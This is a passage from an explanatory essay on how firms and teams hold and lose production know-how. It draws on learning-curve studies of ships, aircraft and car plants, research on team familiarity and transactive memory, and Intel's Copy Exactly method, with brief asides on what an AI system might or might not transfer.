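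Given the plant's records and someone to walk round with a camera, an AI system could probably produce a similar diagnosis for far less than the consultants charged. The control firms' experience suggests that a diagnosis would be enough for some simple practices, but that complex ones would need months of help inside the plant. The trial doesn't show whether an outsider, human or AI, could run the looms without the people who already run them.

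### What remained nine years later

In *Do Management Interventions Last?*, Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues (2020) returned to the firms nine years after the experiment. The treatment plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted but still used far more of them than the control plants. When the researchers asked why practices had lapsed, two of the most common answers were that managers had left and that directors had too little time. A written procedure for a quality meeting remains after a manager leaves, but someone still has to call the meeting and act on what comes up.

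The evidence on performance is less firm. In a working paper, Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues (2018) reported a significant gap between treatment and control plants. The Innovation Growth Lab puts the increase in looms per employee at 26.7 per cent. But in a World Bank brief on the follow-up, Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues (2018) note that neither the larger number of looms nor the smaller number of workers was statistically significant on its own. With only 17 firms, a few unusual ones can easily change the result. Looms per employee is also a rough measure of performance, since it does not count the cloth produced.

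The practices had spread widely from the treated plants to other plants of the same firms, but hardly at all to other firms in the study. This is what we would expect if replication is easier than imitation, because a firm can send somebody from one plant to see the practices working in another. It does not prove that the practices were hard to copy, since owners may never have heard what their competitors were doing, or may have doubted that it would be profitable, as they had before the trial. Some economists explain such lasting gaps differently. They argue that good practices depend on relational contracts, which are informal agreements between managers and workers that a rival cannot obtain by copying the procedure.

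## What is lost when workers leave or production stops, and what passes to a new site?

The Indian mills let some of their new practices lapse when managers left. If organizations remember by doing, as Nelson and Winter claimed, a routine should also decay when a firm stops using it, for instance because it has no orders. New workers should also need time to become good at a job, even with excellent manuals. Researchers have tested both predictions with production records from shipyards, aircraft and vehicle factories, and pizza shops.

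### The learning curve and the retention rate

In 1936 T. P. Wright noticed that the labour, material and overhead needed for each aeroplane fell as the total number built went up. This relationship, the learning curve, is usually written

c = A · K^(−b),

where c is the cost of a unit (often in hours of labour), K is experience, A is the cost of the first unit and b measures how fast costs fall. In the simplest version, K is the number of units built so far. Wright's estimates led engineers to expect a 20 per cent saving with every doubling of output, which corresponds to b = 0.32, since 2^(−0.32) is about 0.80. If the first plane takes 100,000 hours, the second takes 80,000, the fourth 64,000 and the eighth 51,200. Each further saving of 20 per cent requires twice as many planes as the one before, so progress is rapid at first and then slows.

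In this formula a plane built twenty years ago counts for as much as one built last month. Benkard, in *Learning and Forgetting*, a study of aircraft production at Lockheed, finds this hard to believe. Few of the people who built Boeing's 747s in the early 1970s were likely to be with the company decades later. To allow for such losses, Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple let experience wear out:

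K(t) = λ · K(t−1) + q(t−1).

Here q is the number of units made in a period, and λ is the retention rate, the share of accumulated experience that still counts one period later. If λ is 1, the firm forgets nothing and the formula gives the ordinary learning curve.

Suppose λ is 0.75 a month and production stops. After one month 75 per cent of the experience remains, after two months 56 per cent, and after a year 0.75¹², or about 3 per cent. On Wright's curve, the first unit after a year-long break would cost about three times as much as the last one before it. Cost rises by much less than experience falls because the exponent b is small.

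A firm that never stops production also loses experience. If it makes q units every month, its experience levels off at q/(1 − λ), where λ is the retention rate, and its costs then stop falling. This ceiling is only four months' output for λ = 0.75 and 25 months' output for λ = 0.96. Two firms that have built the same total number of units can therefore have different costs if one built most of its units recently.

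Researchers estimate the retention rate from records of output and cost, which do not show who or what lost the know-how. Workers may have left, become rusty, or moved to jobs where their experience was less useful. Benkard points out that an organization can forget in this sense even when no individual in it has forgotten anything.

### Liberty ships and the Lockheed L-1011

In *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990) applied the equation to Liberty ships, standardized cargo vessels that many American yards built during the Second World War. The yards worked from much the same design, so the researchers could compare them. They estimated retention at about 0.75 a month. They also found that yards that started later were more productive from the beginning than the early yards had been, but once in operation, a yard did not seem to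 benefit from what the others were learning.

Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, casts doubt on the earlier findings of rapid forgetting. He used new data from primary sources in the National Archives to control for changes in the mix of ships, because a yard that switches to an unfamiliar vessel may need more labour even if it has not forgotten how to build the old one. His estimates of forgetting were much smaller than the earlier ones and "may well be zero".

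His earlier paper, *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, raises a similar doubt about the learning. At Calship, one of the largest yards, output per worker rose impressively, but the rise was strongly associated with more capital per worker and with lower quality, measured by the probability that a ship would develop fractures serious enough to threaten the crew's lives. A yard that adds equipment and works more hastily can look as if it is learning even when its workers know no more than before. It is therefore safer to use the 3 per cent figure to illustrate the formula than to treat it as a fact about wartime shipyards.

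The evidence from aircraft is stronger. Lockheed built 250 L-1011 airliners between 1970 and 1984, in a market so volatile that annual output ranged from 4 planes to 42. It gave Benkard the labour hours for almost every plane. The hours per plane fell as Wright would have predicted until the 112th, which took 226,000 hours, about a sixth as many as the first. They then rose, despite Lockheed's growing experience, to a second peak at plane 181 in March 1980, when output was growing again.

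On an ordinary learning curve, the labour needed per unit never rises. When Benkard allowed for experience fading over time, the variation his model left unexplained shrank by more than three-quarters. His preferred estimate of the retention rate was 0.96 a month, which leaves 61 per cent of the experience after a year. He estimated b at 0.63, so on his figures a year without production would raise the labour needed for a plane by about 36 per cent. That is a serious loss for a manufacturer, but much smaller than the one in the Liberty ship example.

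Benkard attributes the loss mainly to workers leaving or changing jobs. Aircraft assembly is labour-intensive, and because a crew may spend up to four weeks on one assembly, its members repeat some tasks only rarely. When Lockheed cut production, it laid workers off, and it often could not get the same people back when orders recovered. Its union contract also let senior workers "bump" junior ones out of their jobs during layoffs, and required the company to fill vacancies from within where possible. One opening could move as many as ten people, each of whom had to learn a new position. Workers who changed jobs this way, such as a riveter who bumped an inspector, could become less useful to the firm even if they had forgotten nothing.

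The explanation is plausible, but Benkard lacked the employment records to test it directly. He tested several rival explanations, including a strike in late 1977, input prices and the cost of adjusting the rate of production, and none explained the rise as well as this one did. Others in the industry remained unsure. According to the Minneapolis Fed, Nickelsburg and Pilarski, two economists who had analysed the costs of the MD-80 airliner at McDonnell Douglas, considered whether people forget when production slows or whether other disruptions raise the cost.

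Part of Lockheed's setback came from a change in the product rather than from workers leaving. In 1978 the company began building the L-1011-500, a version with a shorter fuselage and two fewer doors, in the same plants as the older models. Benkard estimates that experience building one type counted only about 70 per cent as much towards building the other, so the first -500 needed about 25 per cent more labour than another plane of the older type would have.

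If departures and reshuffles caused most of the forgetting, an AI system that stayed in the same job and kept complete records might have a retention rate close to 1. But better retention would not increase the share of experience that applied to a new aircraft model. Thirty per cent of the experience with the old plane did not apply to the -500, so even remembering it perfectly would not have helped.

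### Pizza shops with the same owner

*The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations* (Darr, Argote and Epple, 1995) used a year and a half of weekly data from 36 pizza stores in south-western Pennsylvania. The stores all belonged to one franchise and had ten different owners. As a store gained experience, its unit costs fell significantly, but the benefit of that experience wore off rapidly. What one store learned helped other stores with the same owner but not stores with different owners.

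All the stores shared the franchise name and standard methods, so the know-how that stayed within an owner's group was presumably something the franchisor had not written down. The result fits the access limit. As with the Indian mills, though, it does not prove that the know-how was hard to copy, because an owner has little reason to tell a competitor about even a simple trick for laying out the toppings.

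*Franchising, Ownership, and Experience*, a study of restaurant failures in Texas, found that pizza restaurants whose owners had several units benefited from the owner's local experience, but not from experience the owner had gained far away. The know-how may have concerned local customers and suppliers, or owners may visit nearby shops more often.

An AI system that managed every shop belonging to one owner could pass on a lesson simply by copying a file. It would still need permission to learn from shops with other owners. If the Texas results reflect local conditions, it would also have to find out which lessons hold in another town.

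### A new shift on the same line

When a factory adds a second shift, new workers start using equipment that the first shift has already learned to run. If the know-how were entirely in the first shift's heads, the new workers should have to learn almost from scratch. Epple, Argote and Devadas (1991), in *Organizational Learning Curves*, studied a plant that added a second shift and found that much of the knowledge carried over, but not all. Epple, Argote and Murphy (1996), in *An Empirical Investigation of the Microstructure of Knowledge Acquisition and Transfer*, measured how much knowledge carried forward into two-shift operation at a truck plant, how fast each shift learned, and how much the shifts then learned from each other. They also found that learning passed across shifts, and took this as a sign that the gains lay in the wider organization and not in the skills of the line workers.

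The fullest evidence comes from a car assembly plant. *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing* (Levitt, List and Syverson, 2012) uses records of nearly 200,000 cars made over one production year, covering several hundred operations for each car. The plant's computer system logged defects on the line and took some data directly from the tools, such as how tightly a wrench had turned a bolt. When the year began, the company had just redesigned the car for the first time in six years, rearranged the line and replaced individual jobs with teams whose members rotated through related tasks. The layout and tooling then stayed the same all year, so new machinery cannot explain the improvement that followed.

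In mid-August the average car had about 70 defects. Eight weeks later it had about 20, and by the end of the year about 10. Levitt and colleagues estimated b at roughly 0.3, so defects halve with every tenfold increase in cumulative output. Defects fell quickly at first because cumulative output grew a hundredfold in those eight weeks, for which the formula predicts a fall from 70 to about 18. Time without production brought no improvement. Separate inspections of 15 to 20 finished cars a day found a similar fall of about 70 per cent in the first eight to ten weeks, so workers had not just stopped reporting problems.

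The second shift started seven weeks after the first. Its workers had spent the week before watching first-shift workers at the stations they would take over. From the outset they made slightly fewer errors than the first shift was making at the time, rather than starting at 70 defects a car as the first shift had. Over the year their defect rate averaged 5 to 10 per cent lower than the first shift's. Seniority probably does not explain the difference. Syverson told Chicago Booth, his business school's publication, that the second shift was probably less experienced, because the most senior workers tend to choose the first.

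The first shift had evidently changed something besides its own members. Suppose workers keep fitting a bracket slightly crooked, and after a few hundred cars somebody notices that the clamp lets it slip. An engineer replaces the clamp, and from then on even someone who has never heard of the problem fits the bracket straight. It took experienced people to find the solution, but it is now in the equipment. A revised instruction or a better order of work could preserve a solution in a similar way.

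Several other results fit this account. The worst fifth of the stations produced more than 80 per cent of all defects, and stations with many defects on one shift tended to have many on the other. That would be surprising if individual workers' skill were the main cause. High absenteeism raised defect rates only modestly. The most serious faults also declined faster than the minor ones, which suggests that people at the plant were deliberately looking for problems to fix. Levitt and colleagues conclude that most of the gains became part of the plant's physical or organizational capital, and that experience gave managers an opportunity to improve quality but did not improve it by itself.

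A defect on one car raised the error rate on the next fifteen cars along the line, which recalls the dependence among jobs that Nelson and Winter described. This effect did not weaken during the year, so the plant had learned to make fewer defects but had not become better at limiting their effect on later cars.

This second shift is the nearest real counterpart to the imaginary car plant whose whole workforce leaves overnight, and the newcomers did far better than Nelson and Winter's argument might suggest. But they had advantages that the imaginary newcomers lacked. The first shift was still there and had shown them the work for a week. The line was running, the parts were arriving, and the plant's management was in place. Levitt and colleagues acknowledge that the first shift might have passed on its know-how in that week, though they doubt that people could convey several months' learning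 so quickly, and even complete transfer would not explain why the second shift did better than the first. In Nelson and Winter's terms, this was replication with the template in the same building. The study is strong evidence against the idea that each new worker must repeat the original learning, but it does not test what would happen if the experienced workers had gone.

Starting the second shift may also have raised defects on the first. During the second shift's first three weeks, the first shift's defects were roughly 15 per cent higher than its experience would predict, although the difference was statistically significant only in the daily data. Levitt and colleagues suggest that the plant had moved people and attention from preventing errors on the first shift to starting the second.

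Introducing new versions of the car caused the plant more trouble than bringing in new workers. Four months into the year the plant began making a second variant on the same platform, and three months later a third. Both started with high defect rates, and each launch also increased errors on the cars already in production. The second variant caught up with the first after four weeks, but the third never did. It averaged about 16 defects per car over the last twelve weeks, while the other two averaged about 8. As at Lockheed, much of what the plant had learned was specific to a particular product.

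The plant may also have lost know-how over time, but the evidence is weak. Levitt and colleagues estimated that it retained between 93 and 96.5 per cent of its experience each week, which would leave only 3 to 20 per cent after 45 weeks without production. Yet adding forgetting to the model barely improved its fit. Defects were about 6 per cent higher on Mondays than on the best days of the week, perhaps because workers lost some skill over the weekend, but there may be other reasons.

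An AI system that took over such a plant would inherit the improved clamps and procedures, as the second shift did, and would not have to rediscover the reasons for them. This weakens the claim that intelligence is useless in production without years of practice. The system would be worse off if it had to build its own plant from published knowledge, because learning which clamps slip takes a few thousand faulty cars. It might need fewer than people do, however. Some chip makers avoid part of this work by copying a working factory down to small details, but this is only possible if they already have one.

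### Know-how that belongs to two firms

Drilling an oil well usually involves two companies. The producer holds the rights to the oil and plans the well, and a contractor supplies the rig and its crew. Ryan Kellogg (2011), in *Learning by Drilling*, used records from Texas to separate the experience each company gained on its own from what they gained together. A rig that kept working for the same producer improved more than twice as fast as one that changed partners frequently. When a rig moved to another producer, some of the improvement was lost.

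The rig and its crew move from one customer to the next, so neither equipment nor individual skill can easily explain the part that stays behind. That part seems to be what the two companies have learned about each other, such as how the producer's engineers want problems handled. This is an example of the matching limit between firms, and repeated work together has similar effects in small teams. Kellogg also found that producers tended to hire rigs they had already worked with a good deal. That makes sense if joint experience is valuable, but a producer might also keep a rig because the two had suited each other from the start, a possibility Kellogg tried to account for.

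An AI contractor with a complete record of its earlier wells would face the same limit with a new producer, except where the producer could write down its preferences and procedures.

### Rebuilding American shipbuilding

The United States, which built about 2,700 Liberty ships, now builds hardly any large merchant ships. According to the executive order *Restoring America's Maritime Dominance*, which President Trump signed in April 2025, it builds less than 1 per cent of the world's new commercial ships, while China builds about half. The order called for a national plan to revive the industry and incentives for shipbuilders from allied countries to invest in American yards. The South Korean group Hanwha had already bought a yard in Philadelphia in December 2024.

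Output can respond slowly to spending even when production has never stopped, as in naval shipbuilding. The Navy has generally ordered two Virginia-class attack submarines a year since 2011. Shipyards have produced only about 1.1 to 1.2 a year since 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's 2025 reports on the programme. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, reported in *Shipbuilding and Repair* (2025) that the Defense Department spent more than $5.8 billion between 2014 and 2023 to support the industry. Shipyards still had problems with their facilities and with finding and keeping workers, and the Navy had not fully determined whether the support was effective.

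These figures are consistent with a loss of experience that only building ships can restore, but they do not measure that loss. Yards also face late parts and competition for welders, which would slow production even if nobody had forgotten anything. The car plant suggests why reviving commercial shipbuilding may be harder than expanding it. Its second shift could spend a week beside people already doing the job on a working line. An American yard that wants to build large merchant ships has few working examples to learn from at home, and may have to send its people to South Korea or Japan.

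## How much of a team's skill belongs to the team and not to its members?

When a Texas drilling rig moved to a new producer, it lost some of the improvement it had made, although the rig and its crew were the same. If members of a team build up similar joint know-how with each other, the team should get worse when equally skilled strangers replace some of them. Psychologists have tested this in laboratories, and other researchers have looked for the same effect among programmers, surgeons and inventors.

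### Remembering who knows what

Transactive memory is the way a group divides up what its members remember, together with their shared knowledge of who knows what. The psychologist Daniel Wegner developed the idea in the 1980s by thinking about couples. If one partner always pays the bills, the other can forget the details and remember only whom to ask. Wegner, Raymond and Erber (1991), in *Transactive Memory in Close Relationships*, compare this arrangement to computers with separate memories, where each memory holds a short "directory" of what the others contain. Computers, unlike people, can also share a single memory.

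People start the directory of who knows what by guessing from stereotypes, such as those about a stranger's age or sex. They improve it by agreeing who will do a job, finding out what the other person is good at, and noticing who received a piece of information, such as who took the phone call about a party. In Wegner's account, the group also has to decide who will store new information and plan how to find it again. When a couple separates, each person loses access to what the other knew and has to take over subjects they had stopped attending to.

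Wegner and his co-authors tested the idea on 59 couples who had been dating for at least three months. Some people were paired with their partner and others with a stranger from another couple. Each pair studied 64 sentences, each with an underlined item from one of seven categories, such as food, history or television. The pairs could not talk, but they expected a joint test. The researchers told some pairs which member should remember each category and gave the other pairs no such instructions. They then tested everyone separately and counted the items that at least one member of each pair remembered.

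Without instructions, couples remembered 31.4 items on average and strangers 27.6. With instructions, couples remembered only 23.8 and strangers 30.1. (Elsewhere the paper gives 25.4 and 30.8 for the strangers, without explaining the difference.) Wegner and colleagues conclude that the couples already had their own division of labour and that the imposed one interfered with it.

Their figures support a division of labour less strongly than this suggests. In couples without instructions, each partner remembered 18.9 items and the two together covered 31.4, so they must have shared about 6.4. Two people who each remembered 18.9 of the 64 items at random would share about 5.6. Some items are easier for everybody, which would increase the overlap, but there is no sign that the partners had split the list between them. The instructions also lowered each person's recall without making partners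 overlap more. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a familiar partner affects how well people remember than that couples divide the work. *Transactive Memory in Small Intimate Groups* (2018), a review of later research, still counts among the theory's core challenges the measurement of "genuine emergence", a group memory that is more than the sum of its members' memories.

### Building radios with familiar and unfamiliar people

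Liang, Moreland and Argote (1995), in *Group Versus Individual Training and Group Performance*, taught people to assemble transistor radios, some in groups and others individually. A week later everyone worked in groups of three, first to recall the procedure and then to build a radio. People who had trained in a group stayed in it, while those who had trained alone joined new groups. The groups that had trained together remembered more of the procedure and built better radios.

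Liang and colleagues also checked videotapes of the groups for signs that members specialized in different parts of the assembly, worked together smoothly and trusted one another's knowledge of radios. They concluded that group training helped mainly by developing this kind of transactive memory.

People who train together might also do better because they like one another more or have learned how to behave in any group. Moreland, Argote and Ramayya Krishnan tested these explanations in a follow-up. They gave some individually trained people a team-building exercise, and they placed some people who had trained in groups with new colleagues for the test. Only the groups that stayed together did better than people who had just trained individually, so what their members had learned did not transfer to other colleagues.

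In a study published in 2000, Richard Moreland and Larissa Myaskovsky trained people individually, then told them in writing what each member of their new group was good at. These groups of strangers did about as well as groups that had trained together. For a short task with few parts, then, a team can write down who is good at what instead of learning it by training together.

General training in teamwork can also help if it is more thorough than a single exercise. Prichard and Ashleigh (2007) report in *The effects of team-skills training on transactive memory and performance* that teams trained in skills such as setting goals and allocating roles had better transactive memory and performance than untrained teams. A team's directory may also help with tasks other than the one on which the team developed it. *Transactive Memory Systems, Learning, and Learning Transfer* found that groups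 with an existing transactive memory and experience of two related tasks were more likely to grasp the principles behind those tasks.

### A routine for two card players

People can know who is good at what without knowing when to act. Cohen and Bacdayan (1994), in *Organizational Routines Are Stored as Procedural Memory*, studied how two people learn to coordinate their actions, using a card game in which the players cannot talk. The six cards are the two, three and four of one red suit and one black suit. Each player holds one card, hidden from the other player, and the remaining four lie on the table, two of them face down. The players take turns exchanging their card for one on the table, or passing, until one of them puts the red two on a spot called the target. One player may exchange a card with the one on the target only if both cards are the same colour, and the other player only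 if both are the same number. Every move costs the pair money.

Suppose the black four is on the target. The player who must keep the colour can replace it with the black two, and the partner can then replace that with the red two. Alternatively, the player who must keep the number can replace the black four with the red four, and the partner can finish with the red two. The deal determines which plan is shorter. When one player picks up a face-up card, the partner may not know which plan that player is following. Pairs that always follow the same plan avoid this confusion, though they sometimes make unnecessary moves.

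In Cohen and Bacdayan's experiment, the median pair solved more than a quarter of its hands with one sequence, in which both players began by exchanging with the same face-up spot. Pairs that relied on it more heavily needed more moves overall. Egidi and Narduzzo (1997) report these results in *The emergence of path-dependent behaviors in cooperative contexts*. They also ran their own experiment to test whether early experience determined which plan people used. One group of players practised on deals that favoured one plan, and another group practised on deals that favoured the other. Everyone then played the same random deals. Each group continued to use its original plan more often, and some players never used any other, even when theirs suited the cards badly.

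This shows that a routine can outlast the conditions in which it was the best choice, but not that it exists outside the two players' heads. Cohen and Bacdayan argue that each player stores one part of the routine in procedural memory, the memory people use to ride a bicycle. *Perceiving and Remembering Routine Action* (Cohen, 2012) describes this kind of memory as fast, slow to fade and hard to put into words. Experienced players had their next card ready before their partner had moved. Cohen also illustrates the dangers of such habits with a story from the Cuban missile crisis, in which Soviet soldiers ordered to land in Havana unnoticed put on civilian clothes but then formed ranks on the dock and marched away.

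These results fit Simon's view that all learning takes place in individual heads. They also fit Nelson and Winter's claim that what a person knows may be useful only alongside what others know. For example, a player who habitually waits for a certain card saves time if the partner habitually provides it, but wastes time if the partner is following the other plan.

### Measuring team familiarity

Researchers who study real firms can rarely observe habits as closely as this, so they count how often colleagues have worked together. Team familiarity is the number of past projects that two members have shared, averaged over all the pairs in the team:

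F = (sum of shared projects over all pairs) / [n(n − 1)/2],

where n is the number of members. A team of four has 4 × 3/2 = 6 pairs. Suppose Anna has shared four projects with Ben, three with Carla and four with David. Ben has shared two with Carla and three with David, and Carla has shared two with David. The total is 18, so familiarity is 18/6 = 3.

If a stranger replaces David, three of the six pairs fall to zero. The other three pairs have shared nine projects in total, so average familiarity drops to 9/6 = 1.5. Each new project then adds one to every pair, so the average is 2.5 after one project and 3.5 after two. A single replacement lowers the average less in a larger team, because it affects a smaller share of the pairs (9 of 45 in a team of ten).

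The measure counts every shared project equally, regardless of which pair shared it. A team in which one pair has shared nine projects and no other pair has worked together also scores 1.5, although it may work quite differently.

### Programmers and surgical teams

Robert Huckman, Bradley Staats and David Upton applied the measure to projects at an Indian software company in *Team Familiarity, Role Experience, and Performance* (2009). Teams whose members were more familiar with each other performed better. Performance was also consistently related to members' years in a particular role, but not to their years at the company. In a 2013 *Harvard Business Review* article, Huckman and Staats reported that a 50 per cent increase in familiarity was associated with 19 per cent fewer defects and 30 per cent smaller deviations from budget.

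In *Individual Experience and Experience Working Together* (2005), Ray Reagans, Linda Argote and Daria Brooks measured the performance of surgical teams at a teaching hospital by how long joint replacements took. Teams whose members had worked together more often were faster, even after the researchers accounted for individual experience and the hospital's overall experience. More individual experience was associated with slower operations at first and faster ones only later. Experience in a role and experience with colleagues seem to contribute separately to performance.

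Good teams may also stay together because they are good. A manager with a successful group of programmers has good reason to give them the next project, and people who work badly together may ask to leave. Familiarity would then be partly a result of performance. Statistical controls reduce this problem but cannot remove it, because managers know things about a team that do not appear in the data.

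In *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance* (2006), Huckman and Gary Pisano dealt with part of the difficulty by studying cardiac surgeons in Pennsylvania, many of whom operated at several hospitals during the same period. After adjusting for how ill patients were, a surgeon's patients at a hospital were less likely to die if the surgeon had recently done more operations there. Operations at other hospitals brought no significant improvement. Differences in talent between surgeons cannot easily explain this, because a surgeon has the same talent in every hospital.

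But surgeons might do more of their work wherever they get the best results. They may also be learning a hospital's equipment and procedures as well as how to work with its staff, so some of this know-how may not belong to a team. And the finding concerns only the benefit of recent practice. A surgeon who moves to a new hospital still has the skill acquired in years of training.

### When an inventor's partner dies

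Xavier Jaravel, Neviana Petkova and Alex Bell offer the best answer to the objection that good teams stay together. In *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (2018), they used American tax and patent records from 1996 to 2012 to follow inventors whose co-inventor had died prematurely and compare them with similar inventors who had not lost one. Death breaks up good and bad partnerships alike, so a later difference between the groups is much more likely to come from losing the partner.

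After eight years, the survivors were earning about 4 per cent less than they otherwise would have, and their patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, were down by about 15 per cent. Jaravel and colleagues concluded that factors such as the loss of the partner's own ability, contacts or importance to the firm were not the main cause. The effect came from close-knit teams and depended largely on experience that had made the collaboration more valuable over time.

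Based on these figures, inventors seem to keep most of their earning power when they lose a partner, though those who worked closely with the partner lose more. The studies do not give a general figure for the team's share of skill, because each measures the effect of losing or gaining some shared experience, and none compares a complete team with equally able strangers over several years.

Individual skill may matter more when team members don't have to time their actions to each other's. In *Improving Group Performance by Training in Individual Problem Solving*, Bottger and Yetton worked with 80 groups of managers and business students on a problem about surviving on the Moon. They trained members individually to make better use of what they knew. In such a task, one person with a good answer can explain it to the others. A surgeon who needs a clamp at a particular moment depends much more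 on what a colleague is already doing.

How long a team takes to recover also depends on what it has lost. The strangers in the radio experiment needed only a written note about one another's strengths. Pairs in the card game settled into a routine within a session of forty hands. Inventors had still not made up their loss after eight years, perhaps because a research partnership takes years to become valuable, or because suitable new partners are hard to find. The familiarity score suggests that two projects could make up for the loss of a colleague, but this is only arithmetic, not a forecast.

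### What an observer could learn from a team

In the card game, the same plan produces very different sequences of moves depending on the deal, so a person or an AI system watching would have to consider more than the order of the moves. *Routines, Hierarchies of Problems, Procedural Behaviour* (Egidi, 1994) argues from a repetition of the experiment with 32 pairs that players remember simple rules of the form "if this happens, do that" and use them to work out each move, rather than memorizing all the sequences. With enough recorded games, an observer could infer many of these rules, including some that the players could not state, but not how the players would respond to a situation that never arose.

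An observer that replaced one player would have to follow the partner's usual plan, even on deals where another plan was shorter. If it replaced both players and could see both hands, it could choose the better plan each time. Egidi found that players lacked the knowledge a hypothetical supervisor would need to play the best strategy. In this game, then, one observer playing both hands could do better than the team it had watched. An AI system with one memory for every job would also not need to remember which colleague to ask.

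That advantage disappears if the system joins a team of people. It could watch a surgical team and learn which nurse notices bleeding first and what the surgeon's gestures mean. But the team would not yet know what the system notices, when it is likely to be wrong, or what it will do next. A written description of its strengths might help, as it did for the radio builders, but the nurses and surgeons would still need to work with it before they could anticipate its actions.

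## Can a chip maker copy a whole factory?

A surgical team has a handful of members, who can learn one another's habits in a few dozen operations. A chip factory, or fab, had about a thousand direct staff in the late 1990s, according to a journal issue that Intel (1998) published about its own manufacturing. They used two billion dollars' worth of equipment to take each wafer, the disc of silicon that carries the chips, through 300 to 500 steps, and a wafer might return to the same area of the plant more than twenty times. Nobody understood every way one step could affect another. Yet chip makers keep opening new fabs with largely new workforces, which makes them a good test of Nelson and Winter's claim that a firm can reproduce a system no one understands if it has a working original to check against.

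### Yield and ramp-up

Yield is the share of chips on a wafer, or units in a batch, that work. Eugene Meieran, an engineer at Intel, put yield at 40 per cent in 1975 and 85 per cent in 1997. A wafer costs about the same to process however many of its chips work, so a fab with half another's yield spends roughly twice as much per working chip.

High yields are hard to reach because a chip must survive every step. If there are n steps and each succeeds with probability s, independently of the others, the yield is

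y = sⁿ.

With 1,000 steps that each succeed 99.9 per cent of the time, the yield is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. Raising the success rate of each step to 99.99 per cent brings the yield to about 90 per cent. Suppose a company has reached that level and builds a second fab that copies 990 steps exactly but gets ten slightly wrong, so that those ten succeed only 99 per cent of the time. The second fab's yield is about 82 per cent. Real steps are not independent, which can make matters worse, because a small early error may cause damage that appears only several hundred steps later.

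Ramp-up is the period in which a new factory climbs from first output to its planned volume and yield. Terwiesch and Bohn (2001), in *Learning and Process Improvement during Production Ramp-Up*, point out that a firm understands its process least during ramp-up, so yields and production rates are both low. Engineers can learn faster by running experiments, but these take up machines that could be making chips to sell. Ramp-up can reduce profit margins even for an experienced company working in its home country. The gross margin of Taiwan's TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, fell by 1.3 percentage points in the third quarter of 2026, mainly because the company was starting its newest process, according to Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026).

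### Intel's Copy Exactly

In the 1980s Intel's competitors had higher yields and got new processes into production faster. Whenever Intel moved a new technology from development into a factory, performance dropped and then slowly recovered. People at the company called the resulting yield curve the "Intel U".

Chris McDonald, an engineer who had worked on several of the company's factory start-ups, traced the trouble to well-meant changes. A new plant had to requalify its products anyway, so engineers took the chance to buy the latest machines and adjust the settings. This did little harm while processes were simple. At the one-micron generation (the size of the features on the chip), Intel's second and third factories made many such changes, and each went through the same learning curve on its own. At the next generation, a reliability problem delayed a new factory by three months, and it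 took about a year to reach equivalent yields. *Achieving high microprocessor manufacturing output* (Gasser, 1998), also written from inside Intel, blamed "uncontrolled engineering innovation" for limiting output at one micron.

By then, details that engineers had once ignored were affecting the chips. McDonald mentions barometric pressure and the temperature of the rinse water. In one case the length of a hose that cooled an electrode had a "catastrophic effect". Such a cause is hard to find in a plant that differs from the original in many ways. If engineers suspect ten differences, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations of old and new that might explain the fault, compared with only four if they suspect two. Engineers can usually find the cause with far fewer than 1,024 tests, but not if the differences interact.

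Intel's Copy Exactly rule required a new plant to match the development plant in everything that might affect the process, unless copying was physically impossible or a change had an overwhelming competitive benefit. In STVP's *Copy Exactly Establishing Competitive Manufacturing Capabilities* (2024), a talk from Stanford's entrepreneurship programme, an Intel leader recalls announcing the idea at a meeting. When somebody asked whether they would get to vote on it, he replied that they would, but that he had 22 votes, enough to outvote the 21 participants he had counted as they came in.

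The copying covered machines, settings, software, suppliers, plumbing, the clean room and training methods. Engineers asked whether they could use a different vacuum pump, with fewer bends in its pipe, as long as the pressure was the same. The answer was no, because two arrangements that give the same pressure under ideal conditions may behave differently as they age or while the pressure is changing. According to WikiChip, suppliers also could not modify a part once Intel had approved it, and a yearly audit checked that nothing had changed.

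Intel compared the new plant with the original at four levels:

1. The inputs to each machine, such as gas flow, temperature and pressure.
2. The result of each step, such as the thickness or electrical resistance of a film.
3. Small test structures that several steps had built up together.
4. The finished product.

The plant had to pass a statistical test at each level before moving to the next. If it failed, the engineers had to find the cause, going back to the previous level if necessary. They were not allowed to compensate with an adjustment elsewhere. Suppose a film comes out too thin and an engineer runs the machine for longer. The thickness will then be right, but the film may be under a different stress, which nobody is measuring and which may crack a layer added later.

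An engineer at any site could still propose an improvement, but all sites had to adopt it together, normally within a week. Engineers from both plants inspected both production lines and wrote a plan to correct every difference they found. The sites even worked from the same documents rather than copies.

McDonald reports that with these methods, two new factories matched the yields of the development line at the 0.5-micron generation, and all three then improved together. By the 0.25-micron generation, new factories routinely matched the original from their first test wafer. This is Intel's own account of its success, and it compares different generations of technology. Intel's engineers had also gained experience in between, so we can't tell from the figures how much the copying contributed.

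One incident is better evidence of how the method worked. A subtle fault appeared in the fine metal lines on chips from a new plant. Because almost everything else was identical, the engineers had only two possible causes to consider, and a simple experiment identified the right one within a week. Someone had mistyped a recipe, the list of settings for a step. McDonald thought finding the error would have taken many weeks under the old approach.

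Engineers disliked the rule. Their training and their employers had always rewarded them for improving things, and at school copying counts as cheating. The method also requires a working factory to copy, and McDonald warned against using it to develop a new process, which needs creativity. Intel's later history supports his warning, since its 10-nanometre process reached volume production years late, in the 2010s.

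### Copying without knowing what matters

Copy Exactly is an extreme case of replication, which many businesses practice. Winter and Szulanski (2001), in *Replication as Strategy*, argue that a chain of shops or restaurants does more than repeat a simple formula, because it first creates and refines a way of doing business. After this period of exploration, it stops changing the model and reproduces it on a large scale. Exploration is expensive and its outcome is uncertain, so the firm profits mainly by using the result many times.

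They use the name "Arrow core", after the economist Kenneth Arrow, for what a firm would ideally copy. *Tracking a Moving Arrow Core* (Foss, 2009) describes it as the full and correct specification of which features are worth replicating and where they would work. If a firm knew its Arrow core, it could write that down, send it to the new site and ignore everything else, much as the blueprint view of production assumes. In practice, the firm has a working example and a rough idea of which features matter.

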